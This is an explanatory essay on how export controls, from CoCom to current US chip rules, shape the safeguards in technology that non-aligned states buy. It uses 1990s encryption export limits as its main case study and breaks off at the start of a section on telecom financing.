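# How export controls shape the values built into technology that non-aligned states adopt

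## Export controls, non-aligned buyers and the values built into technology

An export control is a rule that bans supplying goods, software, know-how or access to foreign buyers, or requires a licence to do so. In the eighteenth century, Britain banned the export of machinery for making woollen, silk, cotton and linen cloth, and several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get around the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). Modern controls mostly cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. Dual-use items include computer chips, telecom equipment, encryption software and, more recently, some artificial intelligence.

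An export control aimed at one country usually affects buyers in others. A ministry in a third country that cannot get a restricted product on ordinary terms may go without, accept the conditions attached to a licence, or turn to a rival supplier that the control does not cover. The rival's product comes with different factory settings, contract terms and safeguards, which are the features, tests and terms meant to prevent misuse or harm.

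Views differ on whether export controls push third countries toward less safety-conscious suppliers. Some think they do, because buyers refused by careful suppliers turn to worse ones. Others think controls work, because substitutes are too scarce for most refused buyers to find one. A third group doubts both views and thinks buyers' own aims, such as a low price, easy credit or political independence, matter more than controls or scarcity.

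### How a control works

The American system has the widest reach, and its terms are used throughout the debate. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations, the State Department licenses munitions, and the Treasury administers sanctions. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* distinguishes items that are subject to the regulations from items that need a licence, two categories that newspapers often merge. An exporter needs a licence only when a further rule requires one because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it.

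When an exporter needs a licence, the outcome depends heavily on how officials review the application. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse it unless the applicant can show why they should approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. Both are licence requirements, but for a buyer a presumption of denial is close to a ban. In January 2026 BIS moved some advanced AI chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters that meet security and testing conditions, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's review of recent changes.

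Some export controls apply to specific customers. The Entity List is the US list of foreign organisations to which exporters may send controlled items only with a licence. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it. The committee needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, and the list covers organisations that BIS reasonably believes are involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of it. Each entry has its own terms. A September 2025 notice (Federal Register, 2025) required a licence to send one group of organisations any item covered by the export regulations, with a presumption of denial. The same notice added a firm in India, so the list also includes organisations from countries that are not declared rivals of the US.

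The list also changes with diplomacy. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, counted additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, and none between October 2025 and late June 2026. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone. After the American and Chinese presidents held a summit the following month, BIS suspended the extension for a year. A buyer in Indonesia or Kenya with Chinese partners therefore cannot assume the list will stay the same.

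End-use controls restrict exports according to their purpose. BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), for instance, restricts exports for military end uses and to military end users, so a computer that a hospital can import without a licence may need one when an army laboratory orders it. The government can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed letter" instead of making a public rule. Competitors and customers may not learn of the requirement until a delivery fails to arrive.

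US export rules also apply to some goods made abroad. If controlled US components make up more than 25 percent of a foreign-made product's value, the rules cover its re-export. The threshold is 10 percent for a small group of countries under the tightest restrictions, and for a few kinds of item, including certain chipmaking tools, any amount is enough. For example, a hypothetical $1,000 router assembled in Malaysia and bound for Kenya would come under US rules if it contained $300 worth of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $200 worth.

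The foreign-direct-product rules go further. They can cover a product with no American parts if specified US technology or software directly produced it, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment derives from such technology. Each rule applies only to certain destinations or customers, but a chip made in an Asian factory can still need an American licence because of the machines used to make it. A buyer who has been refused a product therefore cannot get it from a third-country supplier that depends on American tools and obeys the American rule. The large gap in the controls is published material. BIS generally has no jurisdiction over software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, for example from a library or an open website, although it still controls some encryption software and files that let a machine tool produce firearm parts.

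Finally, under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. For example, letting a visiting Brazilian engineer read controlled source code at an American laboratory counts as exporting it to Brazil. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States. A parallel rule covers releases outside the United States to a national of another foreign country.

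### From CoCom to Wassenaar, and the legal test of foreign availability

When one government restricts an export, buyers turn to other countries. To prevent this, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom, which had 17 members by the end, had no treaty and worked by consensus. In practice this let any member, most often the United States, veto another member's sale of a controlled item, as the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006) describes. The larger European members often seemed keener to sell than to refuse.

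CoCom ended on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members and now has 42. Members agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items by consensus, but each decides alone whether to approve a given sale. One member may sell what another has refused, which is known as "undercutting". The seller must notify the other members within 60 days if the goods are sensitive and essentially identical to goods refused in the past three years. In 1999 the American delegation proposed a ban on undercutting, but Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked it.

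The Wassenaar Arrangement lists India, South Africa, Mexico, Türkiye and Russia among its participants. China is not a member. In the 1990s American officials attributed its absence to concerns over its weapons exports to Iran and Pakistan and to other shortcomings against the membership criteria. Several states that buy from both sides therefore help write the control lists, while China, the main alternative to American suppliers, has no obligation under them. The arrangement still leads to new controls. In September 2026 the European Union updated its own list to match decisions that Wassenaar and two other regimes took in 2025, adding chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits, among other items (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026).

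China restricts exports too. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that the Ministry of Commerce announced it would add 40 products in AI, biotechnology and solar power to a list that requires registration before export. A buyer that switches from an American to a Chinese supplier to avoid licensing may still face export paperwork.

In the U.S. Code's 2018 *Statement of policy*, Congress describes multilateral controls as the most effective kind, and unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" as generally less effective. The ready supply of a comparable product from outside the controlling states is called foreign availability. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* defines it legally by four criteria. The item must be available in fact to the country in question, come from a non-US source, exist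 in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective, and be of comparable quality.

An exporter that has lost a licence on national-security grounds has 90 days to submit evidence that the item is available abroad. Foreign catalogues, trade articles and photographs are acceptable. Once BIS opens an assessment, the Commerce Secretary has four months to decide. If the Secretary finds foreign availability, the government approves the licence or lifts the control, unless it has foreign-policy reasons not to or the President overrides the finding. A President who overrides it must negotiate with the foreign governments concerned to end the supply.

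This is a strong check on paper, and it used to be stronger. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a 1988 amendment allowed unilateral national-security controls only on items with no foreign availability. The present U.S. Code is softer on emerging technologies, requiring officials only to "take into account" foreign development and the likely effectiveness of a control. The availability procedure also covers only national-security controls, and it excludes the encryption products that moved from the munitions list to Commerce in 1996. Its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now members of Wassenaar, suggesting that the procedure is little used.

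The definition of comparable quality matters for values because it does not mention safeguards. It covers function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability and service life, and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. Two camera systems that recognise faces equally well would count as comparable even if only one logged every search, unless the log was relevant to the purpose of the control. Officials can therefore apply the test correctly without learning how well a substitute protects the people it is used on.

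### Why non-aligned states hedge

A non-aligned state buys from and bargains with rival blocs without committing itself to either, whether or not it belonged to the Cold War's Non-Aligned Movement. Brazil and Indonesia are the usual examples. Brazil has steadily strengthened its diplomatic and technological ties with China while remaining a large market for American firms. Indonesia prefers the United States as a security partner but has long welcomed Chinese investment, and the Chinese firm Huawei helped build its telecom networks. Both cases come from *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025), which argues for promoting American AI exports. Lu and Winter-Levy treat the spread of American standards as a gain. Buyers may disagree, but the article's account of what they want does not depend on that judgment.

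Price matters most to non-aligned buyers, and Chinese cloud providers in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40 percent less than American competitors. Credit matters almost as much, and China's state banks lend for digital infrastructure with few explicit conditions. Many governments also want data centres on their own soil, so that they keep control over their data, and models that work in their own languages. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba advertised support for 119 languages and dialects in its Qwen3 models, while the American company Meta advertised twelve for Llama 4. Lu and Winter-Levy acknowledge that some of this difference may be marketing.

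Lu and Winter-Levy count it as an advantage for Washington that it can limit or cut off computing power supplied through American clouds. That ability also gives countries such as Indonesia and Brazil a good reason to keep a second supplier. A later BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), gives the worry about being cut off some substance. It requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States.

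Hedging is easier for large states than for small ones. A country as large as Indonesia can insist on keeping Chinese equipment and still attract American data centres. Lu and Winter-Levy advise Washington to accept this, because demanding exclusivity would leave it with partners such as Costa Rica and Uruguay. A control therefore usually leads a hedging state to move some orders and keep the rest where they were, and seldom makes it change sides.

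### Three ways a technology carries values

Embedded values are the priorities that a technology carries into use. They are not necessarily good, and the exporter may not have chosen them.

Some values are built into a product's defaults, the way it behaves when nobody changes the settings. In the mid-1990s American firms could export mass-market encryption software under the Commerce Department's lighter rules if it used deliberately weak 40-bit keys and the user could not alter the encryption. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) identified delaying the spread of strong encryption abroad as one of the main purposes of the controls. A foreign buyer of such a program therefore got software built on an American judgment that intelligence access mattered more than the buyer's confidentiality.

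Other values arrive through the conditions of sale and access. The National Research Council found that American exporters of items on the munitions list had to write end-use restrictions into the contract with the foreign recipient, such as a ban on passing the goods to a third party. A recipient that broke the terms could face a lawsuit or criminal charges in American courts, or lose access to all further American exports. Enforcement was slow and uncertain, but the terms placed the buyer under legal obligations that no setting in the product could impose.

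The remaining channel consists of the technical standards, training and rule-writing institutions that develop around a product. Lu and Winter-Levy warn that if a Chinese company builds a data centre on condition that it uses Chinese standards, other suppliers will struggle to connect to it later. They also recommend that the United States embed its own standards in overseas projects, to gain a voice when other states draft rules on privacy and model safety. The mechanism is the same in both cases, and whether it protects anyone depends on the content of the standards, so a buyer has reason to read both sets.

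### Counting poorly safeguarded deployments

Stories of a lost contract don't show what the other refused buyers did, so they can't establish whether a control increases the number of poorly safeguarded systems in the world. In a simple model, a controlled supplier, A, competes with a rival, B. Let q_A be the share of A's deployments that have adequate safeguards, and q_B the same share for B. Suppose A loses L buyers because of the control, with one deployment each. The displacement rate, d, is the share of those buyers that move to B.

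Losing L buyers removes L × (1 − q_A) poorly safeguarded deployments from A's side. The buyers who move add d × L × (1 − q_B) on B's side. The total rises only if the addition is larger than the removal, and since L appears in both it cancels out. A control therefore raises the number of poorly safeguarded deployments only if

d > (1 − q_A) / (1 − q_B)

If A and B are equally careful, the threshold on the right-hand side is 1, which no displacement rate can exceed. The threshold falls as A becomes more careful. When q_A is 95 percent and q_B is 40 percent, it is one twelfth, because a very careful supplier has so few bad deployments for a control to remove that even a small shift of buyers to the rival outweighs them.

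In an invented example, 70 of 100 buyers choose supplier A and 30 choose supplier B. After the government restricts A's exports, 50 choose A, 35 choose B and 15 go without. Adequate safeguards accompany 80 percent of A's deployments and 40 percent of B's.

| | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of A | 70 | 50 |
| Buyers of B | 30 | 35 |
| Buyers with neither | 0 | 15 |
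| Poorly safeguarded deployments (A + B) | 14 + 18 = 32 | 10 + 21 = 31 |
| Adequately safeguarded deployments (A + B) | 56 + 12 = 68 | 40 + 14 = 54 |
| Safeguarded share of all deployments | 68% | about 64% (54 of 85) |

Of the 20 buyers A has lost, 5 have gone to B, a displacement rate of 25 percent. This is below the threshold of 0.2 / 0.6, or one third, so the number of poorly safeguarded deployments falls, though only from 32 to 31. But the safeguarded share of all deployments has also dropped, by more than four percentage points.

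Both results are correct. The control removed 20 of A's deployments, of which 16 had adequate safeguards and 4 did not. Buyers who moved to B added 2 with adequate safeguards and 3 without. Overall, there were 14 fewer deployments with adequate safeguards and one fewer without, so the share with adequate safeguards fell. If nobody had moved to B, leaving 50 buyers of A, 30 of B and 20 with neither, the share would still have fallen, to 65 percent. The average always falls when the more careful of two suppliers loses customers and the other keeps its own, so a falling share is not evidence of displacement.

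The number of badly run systems is the better measure if each one injures people directly, as a surveillance network might. The share is more useful if the concern is which practices become normal in a region. Neither measure accounts for the 15 buyers who went without, some of whom may have wanted the technology for a clinic or a school.

Thirty of B's 35 customers were there before the control, so only the five newcomers could have come because of it. Market share also overstates the effect. B's share rises from 30 to 41 percent, but it would have reached 37.5 percent with no new customers because the market shrank. If two of the five newcomers were already about to leave A for a cheaper loan, A lost only 18 buyers because of the control and only 3 of them went to B, a displacement rate of about 17 percent. In any real case, the hard part is separating buyers like those two from the other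 three, which requires some estimate of what buyers would have done without the control.

The calculation also omits factors, some of which can reverse its answer. The most important is lock-in, the cost of changing supplier once equipment, skills and software depend on the first one. If the government lifts the control in the example after two years, the 15 buyers who went without return to A, but the 5 who moved to B have built on its system and stay. A then has 65 buyers and B has 35, with 34 poorly safeguarded deployments, two more than if the control had never existed. The control had kept the number one lower in each of its two years, so the two extra deployments cancel that gain one year after it ends, and the loss continues for as long as the five stay with B.

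The rival's growth pushes in the same direction. New customers bring B revenue and data, which it can use to cut prices or improve its product and win buyers that A never had. In the example, two extra customers for B from outside the original hundred would be enough to raise the number of poorly safeguarded deployments above 32. B may also become more careful as it grows, if its new customers ask it to, so q_B should not be treated as a constant either.

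The control itself can also change q_A, for better or worse. If licence conditions raised A's safeguarded share from 80 to 90 percent among the 50 buyers who remained, poorly safeguarded deployments would fall to 26, a much bigger effect than any from displacement in this example. The 40-bit limit did the opposite, making the controlled supplier's own product less safe for the person using it.

American law lists the protection of human rights among the aims of export controls, but most of the listed aims concern weapons proliferation, terrorism, critical infrastructure and the military superiority of the United States. A control can keep a weapon from an enemy while leaving third countries with more poorly safeguarded systems, or fail completely at its military task without weakening anyone's safeguards. The ratio measures a side effect, and a government may reasonably decide that the security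 gain is worth it, but it should first know how large the side effect is.

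## How 1990s encryption controls changed the product itself

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the United States, strong computer encryption began as a military and intelligence tool, and the government classed it with weapons. By the 1990s, banks, companies and ordinary computer users wanted it too, and much of their software was American. The government let American firms sell foreign customers a weaker version than the one sold at home, so those customers could end up better protected if they bought from a non-American supplier.

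### From the munitions list to open export

Before 1983 an American firm needed an individual licence from the State Department to export any cryptographic product. The department, which administered the munitions list, had no deadline for deciding, could refuse on grounds as general as the national interest, and did not have to defend its decisions in court. The Commerce Department, which handled dual-use goods, had 120 days to decide and needed specific grounds to refuse, as the National Research Council explained.

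Over the next decade officials moved some products to Commerce, starting with those that only confirm a user's identity or detect tampering. In 1992 they agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, that mass-market software could be exported under the lighter rules if it used one of two named algorithms with a 40-bit key. To prove that a product qualified, the vendor encrypted a sample with a key from the State Department and sent back the result. The council found no specific analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and thought the number most likely came from political bargaining.

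The rules also favoured some customers over others. Products built only for banking could use keys of any length, because officials thought the world's financial system worth protecting. American companies could usually get a licence for strong encryption in their foreign subsidiaries, but foreign companies outside finance could not expect one. A Chinese company owned one multinational's support offices in China, so the usual exception did not easily cover them. Intruders broke in and apparently copied paper documents and computer files, and the council noted that file encryption would have limited the damage.

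The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001) describes how President Clinton transferred control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in late 1996. The administration wanted "key recovery", in which a third party holds a spare key that police can obtain with legal authority. Products with key recovery could use keys of any length. A company could export 56-bit products without it only by agreeing to develop a recovery system within two years. In return for 16 extra bits, it had to promise to build in a way for police to read customers' data. The President's order exempted encryption from the foreign-availability test on the ground that arguing the matter in public would expose classified facts.

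*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reprinted a government advisory committee's findings from September 1998. According to the committee, other countries responded to the American offer by freeing 56-bit products more or less unconditionally, and by 1996 Germany already approved their export to virtually any country. German licences could take months, but firms knew they would get them and could promise delivery in advance.

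Washington then relaxed the controls in stages. In 1998 it dropped the key-recovery promise for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger products to insurers, health organisations and online merchants in selected countries. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that licensing encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Rules issued in January 2000 allowed exports of any key length to private users after one technical review, except in seven countries that Washington listed as supporters of terrorism.

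Licence figures understate the effect of the controls. The Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS) reported in its *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) that officials approved 1,517 of the 1,749 encryption applications in fiscal year 1999 and denied 20. But vendors had told the National Research Council that they often did not apply, because officials had warned them in preliminary talks that their applications would fail. Some foreign customers expected a long wait and did not approach American vendors at all.

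### What 40, 56 and 128 bits meant

A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Someone without the key can try the possible keys one by one, which is called a brute-force search, and on average will find the right one about halfway through.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to break a message protected by a 40-bit key, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, searching every possible key would take the times below.

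| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 830,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | about 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | about 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

Computers got faster, and specialised machines were faster still. By September 1998 a machine built for a quarter of a million dollars had broken a 56-bit key of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American government's own cipher. That month the advisory committee concluded that DES was no longer a serious way to protect valuable secrets, and the government announced it would stop demanding key-recovery plans in return for 56-bit exports. Faster machines hardly help against 128-bit keys, since one a trillion times faster than the student's would still need about 13 trillion years.

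These figures apply to secret keys, which both sides share. Public-key systems let strangers agree on a secret key over an open network. They rely on mathematical problems such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Attackers can solve these problems faster than by trying every possible key, so a public key must be much longer to be equally safe. The 1992 terms also capped public keys in exported software at 512 bits.

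### A key with a part for Washington

Companies knew that 40-bit keys were too short. Lotus Notes was an email and document-sharing program from a subsidiary of IBM, and its developer, Ray Ozzie, announced a compromise in January 1996. According to *Ozzie Outlines New Feature At RSA Data Security Conference*, the new International Edition used 64-bit keys like the North American one but gave the US government exclusive access to 24 of the bits. The program encrypted those 24 bits for the government and attached them to the encrypted data.

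An ordinary thief therefore had to guess all 64 bits of the key, which would have taken about 700,000 years on the student's machine, while American officials had to guess only 40, which would have taken 15 days. IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) quotes Ozzie's explanation: "We were desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution."

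For the customer this was much better than a plain 40-bit product, which anyone with $83,000 and two weeks could break. It also put an American policy into the daily correspondence of foreign institutions, some of which did not know. *Secret Swedish E-Mail Can Be Read by the U.S.A* (Laurin and Froste, 1997), published in the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*, reported that Notes had 400,000 to 500,000 users in Sweden, including the 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax-agency employees and staff of the defence department. Sweden belonged to no military alliance at the time.

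Lotus had announced the arrangement at a conference nearly two years earlier, so anyone who followed the industry could have known about it. But the National Research Council observed that customers bought Notes for its collaboration features, and buyers can easily miss a feature they aren't looking for. A supplier's disclosure does little to help a buyer unless it reaches the person who signs the contract.

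The export limit also weakened software inside the United States, where no law restricted encryption. Netscape sold its web browser in shops with keys of up to 128 bits, but limited the free download, which most Americans used, to export strength because foreigners could download it too. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers would have to replace themselves to get stronger encryption.

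A second version of the code was cheap to write but costly to market, support and maintain, and American software firms made about half their sales abroad. The council concluded that the controls drove large vendors towards a "lowest common denominator" product that could pass export review and still sell at home.

The controls even hindered features that the government wanted to spread. Kerberos, a system for checking the identity of users on a network, could also encrypt their traffic. To avoid the export rules, most sites that distributed it removed all the cryptographic code, including the code that checked identities, although identity checking on its own was exempt.

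### Export-grade encryption in 2015

Web browsers and servers begin a secure connection by agreeing on an encryption method that both support. The engineers who designed web encryption in the 1990s included "export-grade" methods, with 40-bit secret keys and 512-bit public keys, so that American products could work legally with the versions sold abroad. After the export limits ended, many operators left the old methods switched on because they seemed harmless and removing them might cut off older machines.

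In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, a flaw in widely used browsers and security software. An attacker who could interfere with a connection could make these programs accept an export-grade public key they had not requested, if the website still supported such keys. These 512-bit keys had been a serious obstacle in the early 1990s, but by 2015 anyone could break one in hours on rented computers. Logjam, disclosed that May, also downgraded connections to export grade, but through a weakness in the protocol's design. Many websites used the same few large numbers for the key exchange, so an attacker could do one long calculation and reuse it against every site that shared a number. Browser makers and website operators then removed the old options.

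Fifteen years after Washington dropped its encryption export controls, they were still putting at risk people who had never bought an export version, including Americans. Browsers and servers had each kept supporting the old, weak setting to stay compatible with the other, which locked the whole network into it. Foreign browsers that followed the same standard had the same weakness, so a buyer in a third country could have changed supplier in 1996 and still inherited the American limit.

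### What the surveys counted

Industry's main argument against the controls was that foreign customers could get strong encryption elsewhere. The Software Publishers Association searched for such products. *Encryption Policy for the Global Information Infrastructure* (Hoffman, 1995) reports that, as of October 1994, the search had found 870 products in 24 countries, 394 of them made outside the United States. About half of the foreign products used DES, with a key 16 bits longer than an American firm could freely export. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, ran its own count from 1993 to 1997, which Hoffman and colleagues extended in June 1999.

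| Date of count | Products found | Made outside the US | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1994 | 870 | 394 | 45% |
| December 1997 | 1,619 | 656 | 41% |
| June 1999 | foreign products only | 805 | – |
| February 2016 | 865 | 546 | 63% |

For the 1999 survey, Hoffman and colleagues posted a call on specialist mailing lists, searched the web and read trade magazines. In three weeks they added 149 foreign products to the earlier list, bringing the total to 805 from 35 countries. At least 167 of these used algorithms stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. George Washington University, where most of the team worked, later wrote in *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* that the survey arguably helped change the policy.

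*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise when the US and British governments were considering compulsory "back doors", which would let police read encrypted data. The researchers asked readers of a popular security blog for products, then added others from Wikipedia, app stores and code repositories. They treated their total as a lower bound and were sure they could have found dozens more. Judging from marketing material, they saw no difference in quality between American and foreign products. More than a third of the foreign products were open source, so anyone could copy and modify the code.

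The surveys prove that foreign products existed, which is the easier half of the displacement claim. They count a student's free file scrambler and a leading web browser as one product each, and have almost no data on how many people used either. The 1998 advisory committee, which opposed the controls, admitted that counting foreign products did not accurately measure their impact.

The foreign share was also 41 to 45 percent while the controls were in force and 63 percent sixteen years after most of them ended, though it would be expected to fall if the controls had caused it. The two periods are hard to compare, because the internet had made small foreign projects much easier to find and very few of the 1999 products were still in the later list. But a large foreign industry evidently did not need an American export limit to survive.

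The surveys are more useful for showing where a buyer refused American encryption could turn. Most of the rival suppliers were in countries friendly to the United States. In 1999 the United Kingdom, Germany, Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Israel together made almost three-quarters of the foreign encryption products. In 2016 Germany alone had 112 products, while Russia had 17, India 9, China 6 and Brazil 3.

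### What the controls did delay

The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, finished the government's own study in 1995 and published part of it the following January. Reinsch (1996), the under secretary responsible, described the method to a Senate committee in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*. Commercial officers in 31 embassies reported on local demand, NSA analysts tested 28 foreign products, and about 200 software firms received a questionnaire. Only 36 replied, which Reinsch called disappointing. He concluded that many companies were unwilling or unable to quantify their losses.

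The study separated two markets that the product counts had combined. In general-purpose software, such as word processors and databases, the overwhelming majority of products with encryption were American and had few viable foreign rivals. Customers chose a spreadsheet for its other features and accepted whatever encryption came with it, so the controls cost its maker little. In specialised security software, where encryption was the reason to buy, American firms faced real competition from Britain, Germany and Israel. Many of the American firms stayed out of foreign markets because a 40-bit version of such a product was hardly worth selling.

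One of the two agencies behind the study had the job of reading foreign messages, so it had a motive to play down the competition. But some findings went against that interest. In many of the countries surveyed, people thought exportable American encryption was too weak, and in about half of them sources believed the controls had reduced the American market share.

The National Research Council, which had no stake in the licences, reached a similar view in 1996. It judged that the controls had a "nontrivial" effect in slowing the worldwide use of cryptography, because American firms made over half of the world's information-technology sales and very few foreign vendors built encryption into everyday programs. Free tools on the internet were less convenient and came with little support, so people used them less. The council cautioned that encryption was not widely used in the United States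 either, where no controls applied, so part of the delay abroad was probably due to indifference.

*Where the United States Goes the World Will Follow—Won't It?*, a 1999 comment in the *Houston Journal of International Law*, cites the legal scholar Michael Froomkin's argument that American dominance tended to stifle local competitors. The delay therefore also left foreign governments that disliked strong consumer encryption with less need to ban it.

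Lost sales were almost impossible to measure. A foreign customer might leave American vendors off its list because it feared delays or because their prices were too high, and it had no reason to tell them which. The council could not establish the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It did hear of individual losses. In one case, the State Department delayed an American bank's shipment of encryption to a branch in China because of China's human-rights record, and the contract went to a Swiss firm. The branch presumably still got its encryption, and the delay did nothing for human rights in China.

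### When the substitute is stronger

Many foreign vendors advertised that their encryption was stronger than what American firms exported. Cybernetica, an Estonian company, promised long keys and no back doors, and the British firm JCP called exported American tools "crippled". In January 1999 India's defence research organisation warned another government body, the Central Vigilance Commission, that American limits made exported encryption too weak to rely on. The commission replied that it might require Indian financial institutions to buy their security software from Indian suppliers. India made encryption products by then, and the American limits gave it a security reason to favour them in addition to the commercial one.

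Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is the best-documented beneficiary of the controls. German banks wanted to offer internet banking, but their customers' American browsers had only 40-bit encryption. Brokat sold a program that added a 128-bit layer for each session. Within four years it had 250 employees and half of the European internet-banking market. Encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue by then, because Brokat had used the gap in American products to win the banks as customers and then sold them other things.

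The banks' customers kept their American browsers, though, and added a German safeguard, so the security of their data no longer depended on the weak American default. Counting the buyers who switched suppliers would miss this change, because nobody left the controlled supplier.

American firms adapted to the controls by moving encryption work abroad. One set up an independent cryptographic laboratory overseas, from which it could export almost anywhere. Others formed partnerships in which a foreign company added the encryption to an American program. The advisory committee listed German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli firms that gained skills and business from these partnerships.

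A long advertised key did not guarantee a strong product. When the NSA tested foreign software, it found some less secure than advertised, and customers could not tell, according to the Commerce Department press release in the Federation of American Scientists' *PRD/NSC 48*. The National Research Council found the same kind of defect by reading brochures and manuals. These findings contrast with Wolfe's argument in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that foreign products were as good as American ones or better.

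One British product used DES but accepted one-character passwords and ignored capitalization. A six-character password of that kind allows about 2.2 billion combinations, roughly 500 times fewer than a 40-bit key, and the student's machine would have tried them all in 44 minutes at the same speed. An Israeli product had a vendor-supplied "super-password", which is hard to distinguish in principle from the Notes arrangement, except that a company held the access instead of a government. American products were no more reliable. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography got into files protected by four of eight popular American programs in less than two hours.

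The ratio from the previous section can be applied to encryption by counting a deployment as adequately safeguarded if it keeps the customer's data from everyone without the key. Every 40-bit export copy fails this test, so q_A is zero. If a fifth of the rivals' deployments pass, roughly the share of foreign products in 1999 that used the strongest algorithms, the threshold displacement rate is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. The rate cannot exceed 1, so switching could not have increased the number of poorly protected customers.

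American officials, however, wanted a different safeguard. They wanted to be able to read the messages of terrorists and drug traffickers, so they considered a product safer if it allowed this. By that definition, every permitted export has the safeguard and q_A is 1. The threshold therefore drops to zero, and even one buyer who switches to a foreign product whose messages officials can't read makes matters worse. Both calculations are sound, and people who disagree about whether the controls backfired often disagree about what encryption is supposed to prevent.

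The 40-bit limit served even the officials' purpose poorly, because anyone with a fast computer could break the encryption. Reserving access for one government, as Lotus Notes did, protected customers much better from criminals, but foreign buyers had little reason to accept it once they knew. The advisory committee found that foreign governments and security firms were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. The claim was false, but years of pressure for key recovery had made it easy to believe.

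### Software is cheap to copy

The limits of the 1990s rules showed most clearly with software, which anyone can copy perfectly at almost no cost. Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free email-encryption program, and somebody else posted it to an internet discussion group. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years over possible export violations and closed the case without charges in January 1996. By then, PGP was among the most widely used email-encryption programs. The State Department also allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which included printed working code, but refused to allow the export of a disk containing the same code.

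The National Research Council offered the best defence of these decisions. It argued that two copies of a good encryption program abroad did not threaten national security but 20 million might, so a control that only slowed the spread could still be useful. Software can spread that widely with only willing users, but producing telephone exchanges or advanced chips in quantity takes factories, specialised tools and years of experience, so controls on them can keep working long after they would have failed for a program. The council thought governments could control encryption hardware much like ordinary munitions.

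The 1990s are a weak guide to how many refused buyers will find a substitute for goods that take a lot of capital to produce. The start-up Brokat could become a serious rival in four years because writing software takes little capital. Where entry is expensive, refused buyers are more likely to wait or go without, and the few rivals able to serve them may be large firms with government backing. Encryption buyers also did not usually have to choose between blocs, since the substitutes came mostly from Europe, Canada and Israel. The evidence that foreign products were often stronger than the permitted American ones applies only to a control that deliberately lowers the quality of the export version, because a control that simply refuses the sale leaves no American version to compare.

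Other parts of the experience also apply to products that cost more to copy than software. Equipment makers have at least as much reason as software firms to make one version for every market, because a second version may need its own production line as well as its own support. Equipment also stays in service for years and has to work with older models, which is how export-grade encryption lasted until 2015. The council expected purchases of basic business software to be hard to reverse. Lotus found that once about 200 people in a company used Notes, demand spread until the whole company had it. If a foreign program had reached that point first, an American firm would have found it very difficult to replace, even if Washington later loosened its export controls.

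## How credit and switching costs decided telecom suppliers

A national telecom network consists of the base stations that phones connect to by radio, the exchanges and routers that direct the traffic, and the cables between them. It stays in service for a decade or more, but it costs billions of dollars, which a poor country can seldom pay up front. The Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE became leading suppliers to the developing world largely because they could offer financing along with the equipment.

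### State credit, low prices and training

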